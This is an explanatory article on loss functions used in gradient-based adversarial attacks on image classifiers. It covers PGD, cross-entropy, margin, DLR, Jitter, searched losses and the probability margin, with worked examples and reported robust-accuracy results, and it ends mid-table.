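# Loss functions for gradient-based adversarial attacks on neural networks

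## What an attack loss is and how a gradient attack uses it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine learning model gives a wrong answer. For an image classifier, the alteration may be too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial examples matter for security, and they let researchers study worst cases that random testing would miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an adversary who searches for one may well find it.

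Gradient-based attacks are the standard way to look for weaknesses in a neural network. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute how a small change in each pixel would change a numerical score of the output, then shift all the pixels in the direction that raises the score. This score is called the attack's loss function, a term borrowed from training, although developers train a network by reducing the loss and an attacker increases it. Many scores could serve as the loss, and a poor one leaves weaknesses undiscovered, so researchers study which one to use. Some hold that one well-chosen loss is enough. Others change the loss during the attack, run several attacks and keep the result that is worst for the model, or write a new loss for each system they test.

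### The classifier and the perturbation budget

A classifier with K classes turns an input x into K raw scores, the logits, and predicts the class with the highest one. Write z(i) for the logit of class i and y for the correct class. The softmax function converts logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which users read as probabilities:

p(i) = exp z(i) / [exp z(1) + … + exp z(K)]

The conversion keeps the order of the classes, so the most probable class is also the one with the highest logit.

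An attacker who could change an image without limit could simply replace it, so researchers limit the size of the change, measured in a stated norm, to a perturbation budget, epsilon. The infinity-norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) follows common practice in allowing 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour images, and 4/255 on the larger photographs of ImageNet. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight steps. The 2-norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2-norm budget of 1.0 on CIFAR images. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of such an image, this budget allows a change of less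 than five steps each, but the attacker may instead change a few pixels by much more.

Neither norm closely matches human visual perception. Carlini and colleagues call the set-up highly limited, but defend it by arguing that a model that fails under these small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

Research on attack losses is mostly about white-box attacks, in which the attacker has complete knowledge of the model, including its weights. Testers assume this much knowledge because a defence that depends on keeping its design secret is weak. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong class that the attacker chose in advance.

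### Why the attacker needs a surrogate

The attacker wants the model to misclassify the input. The 0-1 loss measures this directly, since it equals 1 when the predicted class differs from y and 0 otherwise. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) describes the attacker's goal as maximising this loss within the budget. However, the gradient of the 0-1 loss is zero wherever the predicted class stays the same, and undefined at the class boundary where the loss jumps. An attacker who starts from a correctly classified image therefore can't use it to choose a direction. Attackers instead maximise a surrogate loss, a differentiable function of the logits that should grow as the input gets closer to being misclassified.

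Raising a surrogate loss does not guarantee a misclassification. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) points out that the usual surrogates came from training, and that the guarantee they provide there does not hold for attacks. A training loss such as cross-entropy is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss (strictly, when the logarithm has base 2), so driving it towards zero forces the error down too. An attack maximizes the loss instead, and an upper bound can rise a long way while the error stays at zero.

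### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to maximise a surrogate is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test. (The attacker ascends; the name comes from the minimising version.) For an infinity-norm budget and a loss L, one step is

new x = Proj[ x + α × sign(∇L) ]

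where α is the step size and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the image forward through the network, compute the loss, and run backward to get the gradient. The weights stay fixed; only the pixels vary.
3. Replace each entry of the gradient by its sign, +1 or −1, and move each pixel by α in that direction.
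4. Project back: if a pixel has moved further than epsilon from its original value, set it to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, often between ten and a few hundred.
6. If the budget of computing time allows, restart from a new random point. One success in any run is enough.

Step 3 uses the sign of the gradient because, if the loss were linear and each pixel could move by at most α, the attacker would gain the most by moving every pixel the full α in whichever direction helps. Taking the sign has a drawback when the loss is not linear. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, note that it discards the relative size of the gradient's entries, so a pixel that hardly matters moves as far as one that matters a lot. For the 2-norm, the attacker instead scales the gradient to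 a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation by a common factor whenever its length exceeds epsilon.

The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size epsilon from the original image. PGD is an optimiser, and its procedure is the same whichever loss L the attacker uses.

### Cross-entropy and the margin loss

Cross-entropy is the commonest choice. It is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

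CE = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log[exp z(1) + … + exp z(K)]

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give its gradient with respect to the input:

∇CE = −(1 − p(y)) ∇z(y) + the sum of p(i) ∇z(i) over all wrong classes i

A step along the cross-entropy gradient pushes the correct logit down with weight 1 − p(y) and every other logit up with weight equal to its probability. The upward weights add up to the downward one.

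The margin loss, which many papers call the Carlini–Wagner loss, is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct one. With m for the leading wrong class,

margin = z(m) − z(y)

∇margin = ∇z(m) − ∇z(y)

The loss uses only two logits, with equal and opposite weights. Changing the image also changes the other logits, since they depend on the same pixels, but the attack doesn't account for how they change.

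Cross-entropy and the margin loss are more similar than their formulas suggest. The margin's gradient jumps whenever a different wrong class takes the lead. *MMA Training* (2018), a paper on training for robustness, smooths the jump by replacing the maximum over wrong logits with the logarithm of their summed exponentials. The gradient of this soft margin is the cross-entropy gradient divided by 1 − p(y). Because that factor is positive, it doesn't change the gradient's signs, so under an infinity-norm budget PGD on cross-entropy takes the same steps as PGD on the soft margin, apart from rounding errors. In that setting, cross-entropy differs from the plain margin in how much weight it gives to wrong classes other than the leading one.

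Their values also differ in meaning. The margin is positive exactly when the model is wrong. (*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) counts a tie, where the margin is zero, as an error, and Robey and colleagues do not, but the difference rarely matters in practice.) Robey and colleagues prove that if the largest margin within the budget is positive, the point that attains it is an adversarial example, and otherwise no adversarial example exists. Cross-entropy has no single value that separates right from wrong predictions. The model must be right when p(y) is above one half and wrong when p(y) is below 1/K, but in between, the answer depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. With ten classes, this in-between range corresponds to losses from 0.69 to 2.30.

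### One step by hand

A classifier with two pixels and three classes is enough to see all this at work. Let class 1 be correct, and let the logits be

z(1) = −2a + b + 2.5

z(2) = 2a + 3b − 1

z(3) = 2a − 5b + 2.3

where a and b are the pixel values. The original image is a = 0.5, b = 0.5, which gives logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.8 and probabilities of 0.524, 0.318 and 0.158. The model is right. Take an infinity-norm budget of 0.10 and a step size of 0.15.

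For cross-entropy, the gradient for pixel a is (−0.476 × −2) + (0.318 × 2) + (0.158 × 2) = 1.90. For pixel b, it is (−0.476 × 1) + (0.318 × 3) + (0.158 × −5) = −0.31. The first is positive and the second is negative, so the step moves the pixels to (0.65, 0.35), and the projection brings them back to (0.60, 0.40).

For the margin loss, the leading wrong class is class 2, so the gradient is (2, 3) − (−2, 1) = (4, 2). Both components are positive, so the step moves the point to (0.65, 0.65), and the projection then moves it to (0.60, 0.60).

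| Point | Logits of classes 1, 2, 3 | Cross-entropy | Margin | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.50, 0.50) | 2.0, 1.5, 0.8 | 0.65 | −0.5 | 1 (right) |
| After the cross-entropy step (0.60, 0.40) | 1.7, 1.4, 1.5 | 0.94 | −0.2 | 1 (right) |
| After the margin step (0.60, 0.60) | 1.9, 2.0, 0.5 | 0.86 | +0.1 | 2 (wrong) |

The cross-entropy step raised cross-entropy more than the other step did, to 0.94 against 0.86, but it failed as an attack because of class 3. That class holds only a third of the wrong-class probability, but its logit responds so strongly to pixel b that it reverses the step's direction for that pixel, and both wrong classes end up just short of the correct one. More steps would not help, because cross-entropy is highest within the allowed square at (0.60, 0.40).

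Restarts would help. From about a quarter of random starting points, those with b above roughly 0.55, cross-entropy leads to (0.60, 0.60) and the attack succeeds. Keeping only the run with the highest final loss would discard that success, so an implementation should check the predicted class as well as the loss. The margin loss also depends on the starting point. From the one start in sixteen where b is below 0.4125, class 3 is the leading wrong class, and the attack climbs to (0.60, 0.40) and stays there. Robey and colleagues' guarantee concerns the maximum of the margin, which gradient steps do not always reach.

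The numbers in this example were chosen to make the two losses disagree. How often this happens on real networks has to be measured.

### What "PGD" and "C&W" mean in a results table

A full description of an attack has to name both the optimiser and the loss, because they are separate parts, but published tables often name only one. "PGD" alone nearly always means PGD with cross-entropy, and Croce and Hein use "PGD-attack" this way. A table that compares a new attack with "PGD" may therefore be comparing two losses, two optimisers or both.

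The name "C&W" has at least three meanings. It can refer to the original attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of using a fixed perturbation budget. It can also refer to the margin loss from that attack, or to PGD run on that loss, which is how Mądry and colleagues use it. On their network for handwritten digits, accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps of "PGD" and 94.0% after 40 steps of "CW". These figures compare two losses under one optimiser, although the names suggest two different attacks.

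The label "C&W" is still used ambiguously, for both the original attack and PGD on the margin loss. Liu and colleagues write in 2026 that they keep their C&W baseline within the budget by the same strategy as PGD, which suggests that they run PGD on the margin loss. Later they describe PGD as gradient ascent and C&W as "direct perturbation minimization", which fits the original attack. Readers cannot tell from the label whether a gain over "C&W" is a gain over the margin loss. Xie and colleagues avoid the problem by including the loss in the attack's name, with separate columns for PGD on cross-entropy, PGD on the margin and so on.

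### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

The usual summary of an attack is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly afterwards. A successful attack on an input proves that the model misclassifies some altered image within the budget, but when an attack fails, we can't tell whether no such image exists or the attack missed it. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high but not too low. Carlini and Wagner write that attacks give an upper bound on robustness, while mathematical proofs give a lower bound and are much harder to obtain. Computing the true figure would require searching every allowed change to every image, which Carlini and colleagues describe as usually intractable.

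In Mądry and colleagues' 2017 results, the upper bound on a digit network's robust accuracy fell as they attacked the same network with more effort. Accuracy was 95.6% against the single-step attack. Against PGD, it was 93.2% with 40 steps and 91.8% with 100, and 20 restarts lowered those figures to 90.4% and 89.3%. A better loss can also lower measured accuracy, so the choice of loss affects how far a claim of robustness can be trusted. For the same reason, AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, counts an input as robust only if it survives all of them.

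### Two conventions for the success rate

Other papers report an attack success rate, but its denominator varies. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides the number of successes by the number of inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. This convention is stricter and more natural, because it excludes errors the model makes without an attack. However, Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that papers differ on whether the original input must be correctly classified.

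Liu and colleagues' 2026 table of success rates on ImageNet counts inputs that the model misclassified before any attack as successes, so its row for no attack has entries from 21% to 49%. For one of the six models, a version of the image-and-text system CLIP, such inputs account for nearly half of the 99% success rate.

When a paper also gives the clean error rate, the looser success rate can be converted to the stricter one. If e is the clean error and s the looser success rate, both as fractions, the stricter rate is (s − e) / (1 − e). The conversion preserves the ranking of attacks on a single model and slightly widens the gaps between them, but it can change the ranking of models. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, gives infinity-norm error rates under AutoAttack for several defences on CIFAR-10, and refers to differences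 between these rates as differences in attack success rate. HAT has an error of 47.2% and LOAT 48.4%, so HAT looks more robust. But their clean errors are 13.3% and 15.7%, so on the stricter convention the attack succeeds against 39.2% of HAT's correct answers and 38.8% of LOAT's, which reverses the order.

Either order is acceptable. The looser rate is one minus robust accuracy and measures how often the model fails in total, while the stricter one measures only the failures that the attack causes. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to report clean accuracy alongside the result under attack, which lets a reader work out either rate.

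## The view that one well-chosen loss is enough

On this view, gradient attacks miss weaknesses mainly because they maximise the wrong loss. If high loss coincided with misclassification and gradient steps could reach it, a single run would find an adversarial example almost whenever one existed, and evaluators would have little need for an ensemble such as AutoAttack. The best figure in favour of this view comes from Xie and colleagues, whose 100-step attack left robust accuracy only 0.12 percentage points higher on average, across 29 image classifiers, than AutoAttack, which takes 4,900 steps. The question matters in practice because many evaluators rely on one attack. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that PGD and its variants, such as Auto-PGD (APGD), which adds momentum and sets its own step size, had almost become the universal benchmark.

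*Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search* (Xia, Li and Li, 2021) splits an attack's shortfall into two gaps. The first is between the model's true worst-case error and its error at the points where the loss is highest, and the second is between its error at those points and its error at the points the optimiser actually reaches. A loss that is positive exactly when the model is wrong closes the first gap, as Robey and colleagues proved for the margin. Cross-entropy does not close it, because in the two-pixel example the model was still right at the point where cross-entropy was highest. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs another such case. Among losses that close the first gap, the choice can affect only the second, through how easily gradient steps increase the loss.

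### The minimum-distance attack and its seven objectives

The search for a better loss began with an attack that had no fixed budget. For a chosen target class t, Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change δ that makes the model answer t, by minimising

D(x, x + δ) + c × f(x + δ)

Here D is the distance between the two images, f is zero or negative exactly when the model's prediction is t, and the constant c sets the weight of f. If c is too small, the search stays close to the original image and fails. If c is too large, the distance term has little influence and the change is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that still succeeds usually works best. They searched for it with 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser, so one image and one target could take 200,000 gradient evaluations. But the attack gives a distance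 for each image, while PGD gives only success or failure at one budget.

They compared seven candidates for f. In the table below, m is the strongest class other than t, (a)⁺ is a when a is positive and 0 otherwise, and softplus(a) = log(1 + exp a) is a smooth version of (a)⁺. The results are for handwritten digits with randomly chosen targets.

| Candidate | What the attack minimises | Mean 2-norm distance | Success rate |
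|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | cross-entropy for class t, adjusted by a constant | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2 | (p(m) − p(t))⁺ | 3.22 | 44% |
| f3 | softplus(p(m) − p(t)) − log 2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4 | (0.5 − p(t))⁺ | 4.03 | 55% |
| f5 | −log(2p(t)) | 3.58 | 100% |
| f6 | (z(m) − z(t))⁺ | 3.47 | 100% |
| f7 | softplus(z(m) − z(t)) − log 2 | 3.53 | 100% |

The mean distances include only successful attacks, so the low figure for f2 reflects the easy cases it solved. Of the four functions that always succeeded, the logit margin f6 needed the smallest changes. The gap widened when the target was the hardest class for each image. The functions f2, f3 and f4 then succeeded at most 24% of the time, and the mean distance was 6.03 for f6 against 7.76 for f1.

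Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to the shape of the softmax. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, they found that the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. They measured gradients about half a million times smaller near the original image than at the closest adversarial example. The search therefore needs an enormous c to start moving, about a million on average for f4. Once the probability starts to rise, the same c makes f far outweigh the distance term, so the search moves in whatever direction lowers f fastest. No fixed c works well in both phases. The logit margin has a steady gradient, so one c can work throughout.

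This explanation fits f4 well but cross-entropy less so. Ozbulak and colleagues showed that the gradient of cross-entropy for a target class is at full strength at the start, when the model is confident in another class, and vanishes only after the target has become the top class. The printed formulas for f1 and f5 appear to contain misprints. The sign in f1 would drive the search away from the target, and f5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The table above gives the likely intended versions. If those are right, f5 is cross-entropy minus a constant and has the same gradient as f1, and its result was within about 3% of that of the winning margin loss. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against using probabilities as the objective in this kind of attack than against using cross-entropy.

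The cut-off at zero in f6 also suits the distance term. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out that once the target class has the highest logit, f is zero and the search only shrinks the change to the input. Most later attacks dropped the distance term and kept the logit margin.

### DLR and the scale of the logits

Carlini and Wagner built their attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Defensive distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, such as 100, and removes the division when the network is in use. The network learns to compensate with bigger logits, whose absolute values summed to 482 on average in Carlini and Wagner's experiment, up from 5.8. Cross-entropy attacks stalled on these networks, but the new attack succeeded every time.

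Since multiplying all the logits by a positive constant never changes the predicted class, Croce and Hein argued that it shouldn't change the loss either. Their difference of logits ratio, or DLR, divides the margin by another difference of logits:

DLR = [z(m) − z(y)] / [largest logit − third-largest logit]

Here y is again the correct class and m the leading wrong one. DLR has the property they wanted. If we add the same number b to every logit, b cancels in both the top and the bottom, because each is a difference. If we multiply every logit by a positive number a, the classes keep their order, and the top and the bottom both gain a factor a, which cancels. Because the bottom is positive, DLR always has the same sign as the margin, as *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* also explains. For a correctly classified image, DLR lies between −1 and 0.

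The classifier with logits 2.0, 1.5 and 0.8, where class 1 is correct, shows the difference when all three are multiplied by 100.

| Loss | Logits 2.0, 1.5, 0.8 | Logits 200, 150, 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.65 | about 2 × 10⁻²² |
| Margin | −0.5 | −50 |
| DLR | −0.42 | −0.42 |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the cross-entropy in the last column is exactly zero because the probability of the correct class rounds to 1. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model for which almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero for the same reason. Its accuracy was 79.7% under APGD when the attack maximized cross-entropy, and 44.5% when it maximized DLR with five restarts. Dividing the logits by a constant also fixed the cross-entropy attack. The MIFPE loss, which *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) builds on, rescales the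 logits to limit rounding error.

The margin loss suffers much less from scale. Under an infinity-norm budget, PGD takes the same signed steps whether the margin is −0.5 or −50. Croce and Hein write only that an extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble. DLR takes different steps from the margin for another reason, which is the third logit in its denominator. Write k for the third-placed class. For a correctly classified image, the gradient of DLR is a positive multiple of

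[z(y) − z(k)] ∇z(m) − [z(m) − z(k)] ∇z(y) − [z(y) − z(m)] ∇z(k)

In the example, DLR gives the leading wrong class a weight of 1.2, the correct class −0.7 and the third class −0.5. A step on DLR therefore raises the leading wrong class and lowers the other two, whereas cross-entropy would raise the third class too. As the leading wrong class's logit approaches the correct one's, the third class's weight shrinks to zero and DLR takes the same direction as the margin.

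Across 43 models trained for infinity-norm robustness, APGD reduced average accuracy to 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. With ordinary PGD plus momentum, at the step size that most often worked best, the margin loss and DLR were nearly equal, at 50.4% and 50.5%. DLR's advantage was in avoiding bad failures, since on individual models the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Croce and Hein made APGD with DLR one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, and didn't conclude that DLR was enough on its own.

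DLR has done worse in later tests. In those by Xie and colleagues, PGD left lower accuracy with the plain margin loss than with DLR on 28 of 29 models. DLR also needs at least three classes. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports using a "modified DLR" whose formula has no denominator, which makes it the margin loss. This loss replaced cross-entropy because APGD on cross-entropy could not bring one of the models down to 0% accuracy with a budget of 255/255, even after extensive tuning. That budget lets an attacker turn any image into any other, so the true robust accuracy of a working classifier is zero.

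### Jitter

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, looked for patterns in the remaining failures. They ran APGD with DLR against 19 CIFAR-10 models trained for robustness and recorded the misclassifications. These clustered in a few pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks, so the attacks rarely explored most other classes. Weak testing had most inflated the measured robustness of four models, all of which had unusual outputs. Two were overconfident, and the other two had logits so close to zero that their probabilities barely changed between attack steps.

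Their loss, Jitter, addresses both problems. At each step the attack does the following.

1. It divides the logits by the largest absolute value among them, multiplies by 10 and applies the softmax, so that very large and very small logits end up in the same range.
2. It adds fresh random noise to the resulting probabilities.
3. It takes the Euclidean distance from this noisy vector to the ideal answer, which has 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and climbs that distance.
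4. Once the model errs, it divides the distance by the size of the perturbation, so that later steps look for a smaller change.

The noise changes how much weight each class gets in the gradient, so some steps push towards classes the attack would otherwise neglect. Adding the same noise to a cross-entropy attack had no effect, because cross-entropy depends only on the output for the correct class.

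With 100 steps of APGD, Jitter left lower accuracy than cross-entropy, the margin and DLR on all 19 models. Its median lead over the best of the three was about half a point. The largest lead, 13.8 points, came from one of the models with tiny logits. That model kept 52.3% accuracy under cross-entropy and 21.3% under DLR. Rescaling the logits lowered its accuracy under cross-entropy to 18.3%. Then replacing cross-entropy with the Euclidean distance barely helped, but adding Jitter's noise lowered accuracy to 7.5%.

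Schwinn and colleagues chose Jitter's noise level for each model from five values, using 100 test images. The rival losses had no such setting, which may explain part of Jitter's smaller leads. One run of Jitter was also not enough, since five restarts of 200 steps lowered one model's robust accuracy from 7.5% to 1.0% and another's from 47.9% to 43.6%. Croce and Hein had already measured the second model at 41.4% with AutoAttack.

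Jitter's success counts against the idea that a loss should track misclassification closely. Without the noise, if the rescaled probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 and the first class is correct, the model is right and the distance is 0.81. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.55 and 0, the model is wrong, yet the distance is lower, at 0.78. Jitter, like cross-entropy, therefore has no value that separates right answers from wrong ones, but it beat two losses that have one. Its gains must come from the second of the two gaps, between the best available point and the point the search reaches.

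### Losses found by automated search

Xia and colleagues used a program to design the loss. It builds formulas as trees from twelve operations, such as addition, exponential, maximum and softmax, applied to the logits, the correct label and the constants 0 and 1. It scores each formula by running ten steps of PGD on 1,000 images and counting the model's errors. The best formulas then exchange branches and mutate, over 50 generations of 100 formulas each. On ten models, the resulting losses reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 points more than the best handmade loss did. But the search was unreliable. When it was repeated 15 times on each of six models, 8 to 12 of the 15 runs on each model beat the handmade losses.

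They then simplified five of the winning formulas. The easiest to read is the sum over all classes i of

exp(10 × p(i) / p(top))

where p(top) is the highest probability of any class. The top class always contributes exp(10), about 22,000, which is a constant. Every other class contributes more as its probability approaches the top one, and the exponential makes the closest rival dominate. In the example with probabilities 0.524, 0.318 and 0.158, the two wrong classes contribute 431 and 20. Their weights in the gradient differ by a factor of 43, against a factor of 2 for cross-entropy. The formula therefore works much like the margin loss, with a slight pull from the other classes.

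This loss does not use the correct label. It is highest where classes tie, so maximising it moves the image towards a boundary from either side, and the attack succeeds when a step carries the image across. Two more of the five formulas also leave out the label, and both are among the three best performers. Xia and colleagues suggest that the searched losses do better because they agree more closely with the 0-1 loss around a given image and are easier to maximise by gradient ascent. Their evidence is a set of plots for images on which a handmade loss had failed and a searched one had succeeded, so it illustrates these two reasons without measuring them. The first reason does not easily explain the success of a loss that doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so the second seems more important.

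All five formulas carried over to seven models that were not used in the search. They did worse than the handmade losses in only three of 210 accuracy measurements across three budgets. On the five of these models that Croce and Hein also tested, one run of APGD with the best searched loss, a nested formula that lowers the top probability, came within 0.25 to 0.87 points of AutoAttack. It also beat Jitter on all five with the same number of steps. These results are among the best support for the single-loss view, but the seven models were again CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on adversarial examples, and the formulas may not suit other kinds of model. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025) later reused four of the formulas in *MOS-Attack*, which maximizes eight losses together, arguing that single-loss attacks miss possible gains.

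### The probability margin loss

Xie and colleagues returned to a handmade formula, and a very simple one. Their probability margin loss is the highest wrong-class probability minus the probability of the correct class:

PM = p(m) − p(y)

It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Its gradient follows from a general rule for logarithms, ∇log p = ∇p / p, which rearranges to ∇p = p ∇log p. Applying it to both terms gives

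∇PM = p(m) ∇log p(m) − p(y) ∇log p(y)

Since untargeted cross-entropy is −log p(y), and the targeted version, written as something to climb, is log p(m), the equation reads

∇PM = p(y) × (gradient of untargeted cross-entropy) + p(m) × (gradient of targeted cross-entropy)

At the start of an attack, p(y) is usually much larger than p(m), so the untargeted part dominates and pushes every wrong class up somewhat. As the attack nears success, the two weights become equal and the terms for all the other classes cancel. This leaves p(m) × [∇z(m) − ∇z(y)], which has the direction of the logit margin's gradient.

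Let d be the lead of the correct class, p(y) − p(m). In the gradient with respect to the logits, the probability margin weights the leading wrong class, relative to the other wrong classes, (1 + d)/d times as heavily as cross-entropy does. This factor grows gradually as the lead shrinks, from about 2 when the model is almost certain of the correct class to 6 when the lead is 0.2 and 21 when it is 0.05. In the two-pixel example, where the lead is 0.21, the factor is large enough to correct the direction of the step for pixel b, so a single step on the probability margin produces the adversarial example that cross-entropy missed.

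Carlini and Wagner's f2 is the targeted version of the same loss, and it failed on more than half of its targets. Two differences probably explain why the loss worked better for Xie and colleagues. First, Carlini and Wagner's attack had to balance f against distance, so a tiny gradient was a serious problem, whereas signed PGD steps don't depend on the gradient's size. Second, Carlini and Wagner attacked ordinary networks, which tend to be very confident, while Xie and colleagues took their 29 models from the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models trained to resist attack. Such models are less confident, and Schwinn and colleagues found an average confidence of about 0.67 in most of the ones they tested.

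The probability margin still has the same weakness as cross-entropy. If the logits in the example are 200, 150 and 80, the margin is −1 to within rounding and its gradient almost vanishes. Good results on the leaderboard's models therefore don't guarantee good results on a model with very large logits, the case that DLR was meant to handle.

The next table shows averages of the robust accuracies that Xie and colleagues report. Their full method is the Probability Margin Attack (PMA). The three PGD columns differ only in the loss.

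| Models | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | PGD, probability margin | PMA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 70.55% | 68.58% | 68.26% | 67.48% | 67.40% |
| CIFAR-100 (8) | 41.14% | 38.21% | 37.74% | 36.98% | 36.82% |
| ImageNet (11) | 56.66% | 55.63% | 54.28% | 53.66% | 53.54% |
| All 29 | 57.17% | 55.29% | 54.54% | 53.82% | 53.70% |

Under plain PGD, the probability margin loss reduced accuracy the most on all 29 models. It beat the best older loss by at most 0.75 points on CIFAR-10 but by up to 1.56 on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The balance between its two terms matters little. On six models, multiplying one of them, p(m), by 0.5 to 1.5 changed the result by less than 0.6 points.

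PMA comes even closer to AutoAttack. It did better on two models, tied on one and did worse on 26, by at most 0.37 points. Xie and colleagues count the tie when they write that PMA surpasses AutoAttack on three models. AutoAttack's figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so an attack that matches them may still miss some adversarial examples.

PMA, however, uses two losses. In the version behind these figures, the first 25 of its 100 steps maximize −p(y), which has the same gradient direction as cross-entropy, and the remaining 75 maximize the probability margin. The step size also starts large and shrinks within each stage. Under plain PGD, the probability margin ends 0.83 points above AutoAttack on average, and adding the two stages and the step-size schedule removes about six sevenths of that gap. These additions help the older margin loss even more. Margin decomposition, an earlier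 two-stage attack based on logits, ends only 0.28 points above AutoAttack. Switching from the margin to the probability margin narrows the gap by 0.75 points under plain PGD but by only 0.16 within the two-stage design, so a better schedule can provide much of the same improvement as a better loss.

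## The view that the loss should change during the attack

PMA's two-stage schedule is one example of a staged loss, in which the attack maximizes one loss for part of a run and then continues from the point it has reached with another. The argument for switching is that every loss stalls on some images, but different losses often stall on different images. When one loss stops rising, another can usually still be increased from the same point. Switching adds no gradient evaluations, because each step needs one whichever loss it uses.

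In the two-pixel example, cross-entropy failed where the margin loss succeeded. Antoniou and colleagues built a case that goes the other way. Their classifier has two inputs, a and b, and three classes:

z(1) = 0.3a − 0.3b

z(2) = a − 0.01b

z(3) = −0.25a + 0.75b

The image is a = −0.45, b = −0.8, and class 1 is correct. The logits are 0.105, −0.442 and −0.488, so class 2 is the highest-scoring wrong class and the margin attack moves towards the boundary with class 2. That boundary is 0.72 away in the 2-norm, while the boundary with class 3 is only 0.50 away because the gap between the logits of classes 1 and 3 can close faster. The budget printed in the paper, 0.4, is too small to reach either boundary, but the example works as described with a budget of 0.6. The margin attack stops at the edge of the allowed disc, where the logit of class 1 is still the highest by about 0.09. The cross-entropy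 attack gives weight to both wrong classes, turns towards class 3 and succeeds. Antoniou and colleagues also plot a run that is stuck for 25 steps with the margin loss and escapes after a switch to cross-entropy.

### Margin decomposition

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) traces some failures of the margin loss to its two terms. The gradient of the margin is the sum of one gradient that raises the leading wrong logit, z(m), and another that lowers the correct logit, z(y). Where the two have opposite signs on a pixel, the larger one decides the sign of the step. If the same term has the larger gradient on most of these pixels, it almost alone determines the direction of the attack. The paper illustrates this with a single input that starts at 0 and may move by up to 2 in either direction. The term that lowers the correct logit has a large gradient in the positive direction,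 and the term that raises the wrong logit has a small gradient in the negative direction. The attack therefore ends at +2, where the model still classifies the input correctly, although it misclassifies the input at −2.

Their gradient imbalance ratio measures how one-sided this contest is. It counts only the pixels on which the two terms disagree:

r1 = the sum of |∂margin/∂x(i)| over pixels where the z(m) term is larger

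r2 = the same sum over pixels where the −z(y) term is larger

ratio = the larger of r1/r2 and r2/r1

An attack can succeed even when the ratio is high. In the two-pixel example, the terms disagree only on pixel b, where the leading wrong class's term outweighs the other by 3 to 1. The ratio is therefore infinite, yet the margin step succeeds. Ma and colleagues also warn against using the ratio to measure robustness, because it describes the gradients only at the start and can change during the attack.

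Their attack, margin decomposition, begins with one term at a time. With 100 steps per run, it proceeds as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. For 20 steps, climb a single term. This is z(m) in one run and −z(y) in the next.
3. For the remaining 80 steps, climb the full margin, z(m) − z(y).
4. In each stage, begin with a step size of twice the budget and shrink it towards zero along a cosine curve.
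5. Restart with the other term, and keep the best point from all runs.

Ma and colleagues tested margin decomposition on 17 CIFAR-10 defences, all of which train on adversarial examples. On every defence, it left lower accuracy than the best of four earlier untargeted attacks, and on six the difference exceeded two percentage points. The table shows four of those six. On these four, PGD with either cross-entropy or the margin as its loss left accuracy more than 20 points higher than margin decomposition did. The table also includes TRADES, a widely used training method, for contrast. The last column gives results for a version of margin decomposition that targets each wrong class in turn.

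| Defence | PGD on the margin | Best of the four earlier attacks | Margin decomposition | Margin decomposition, every target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
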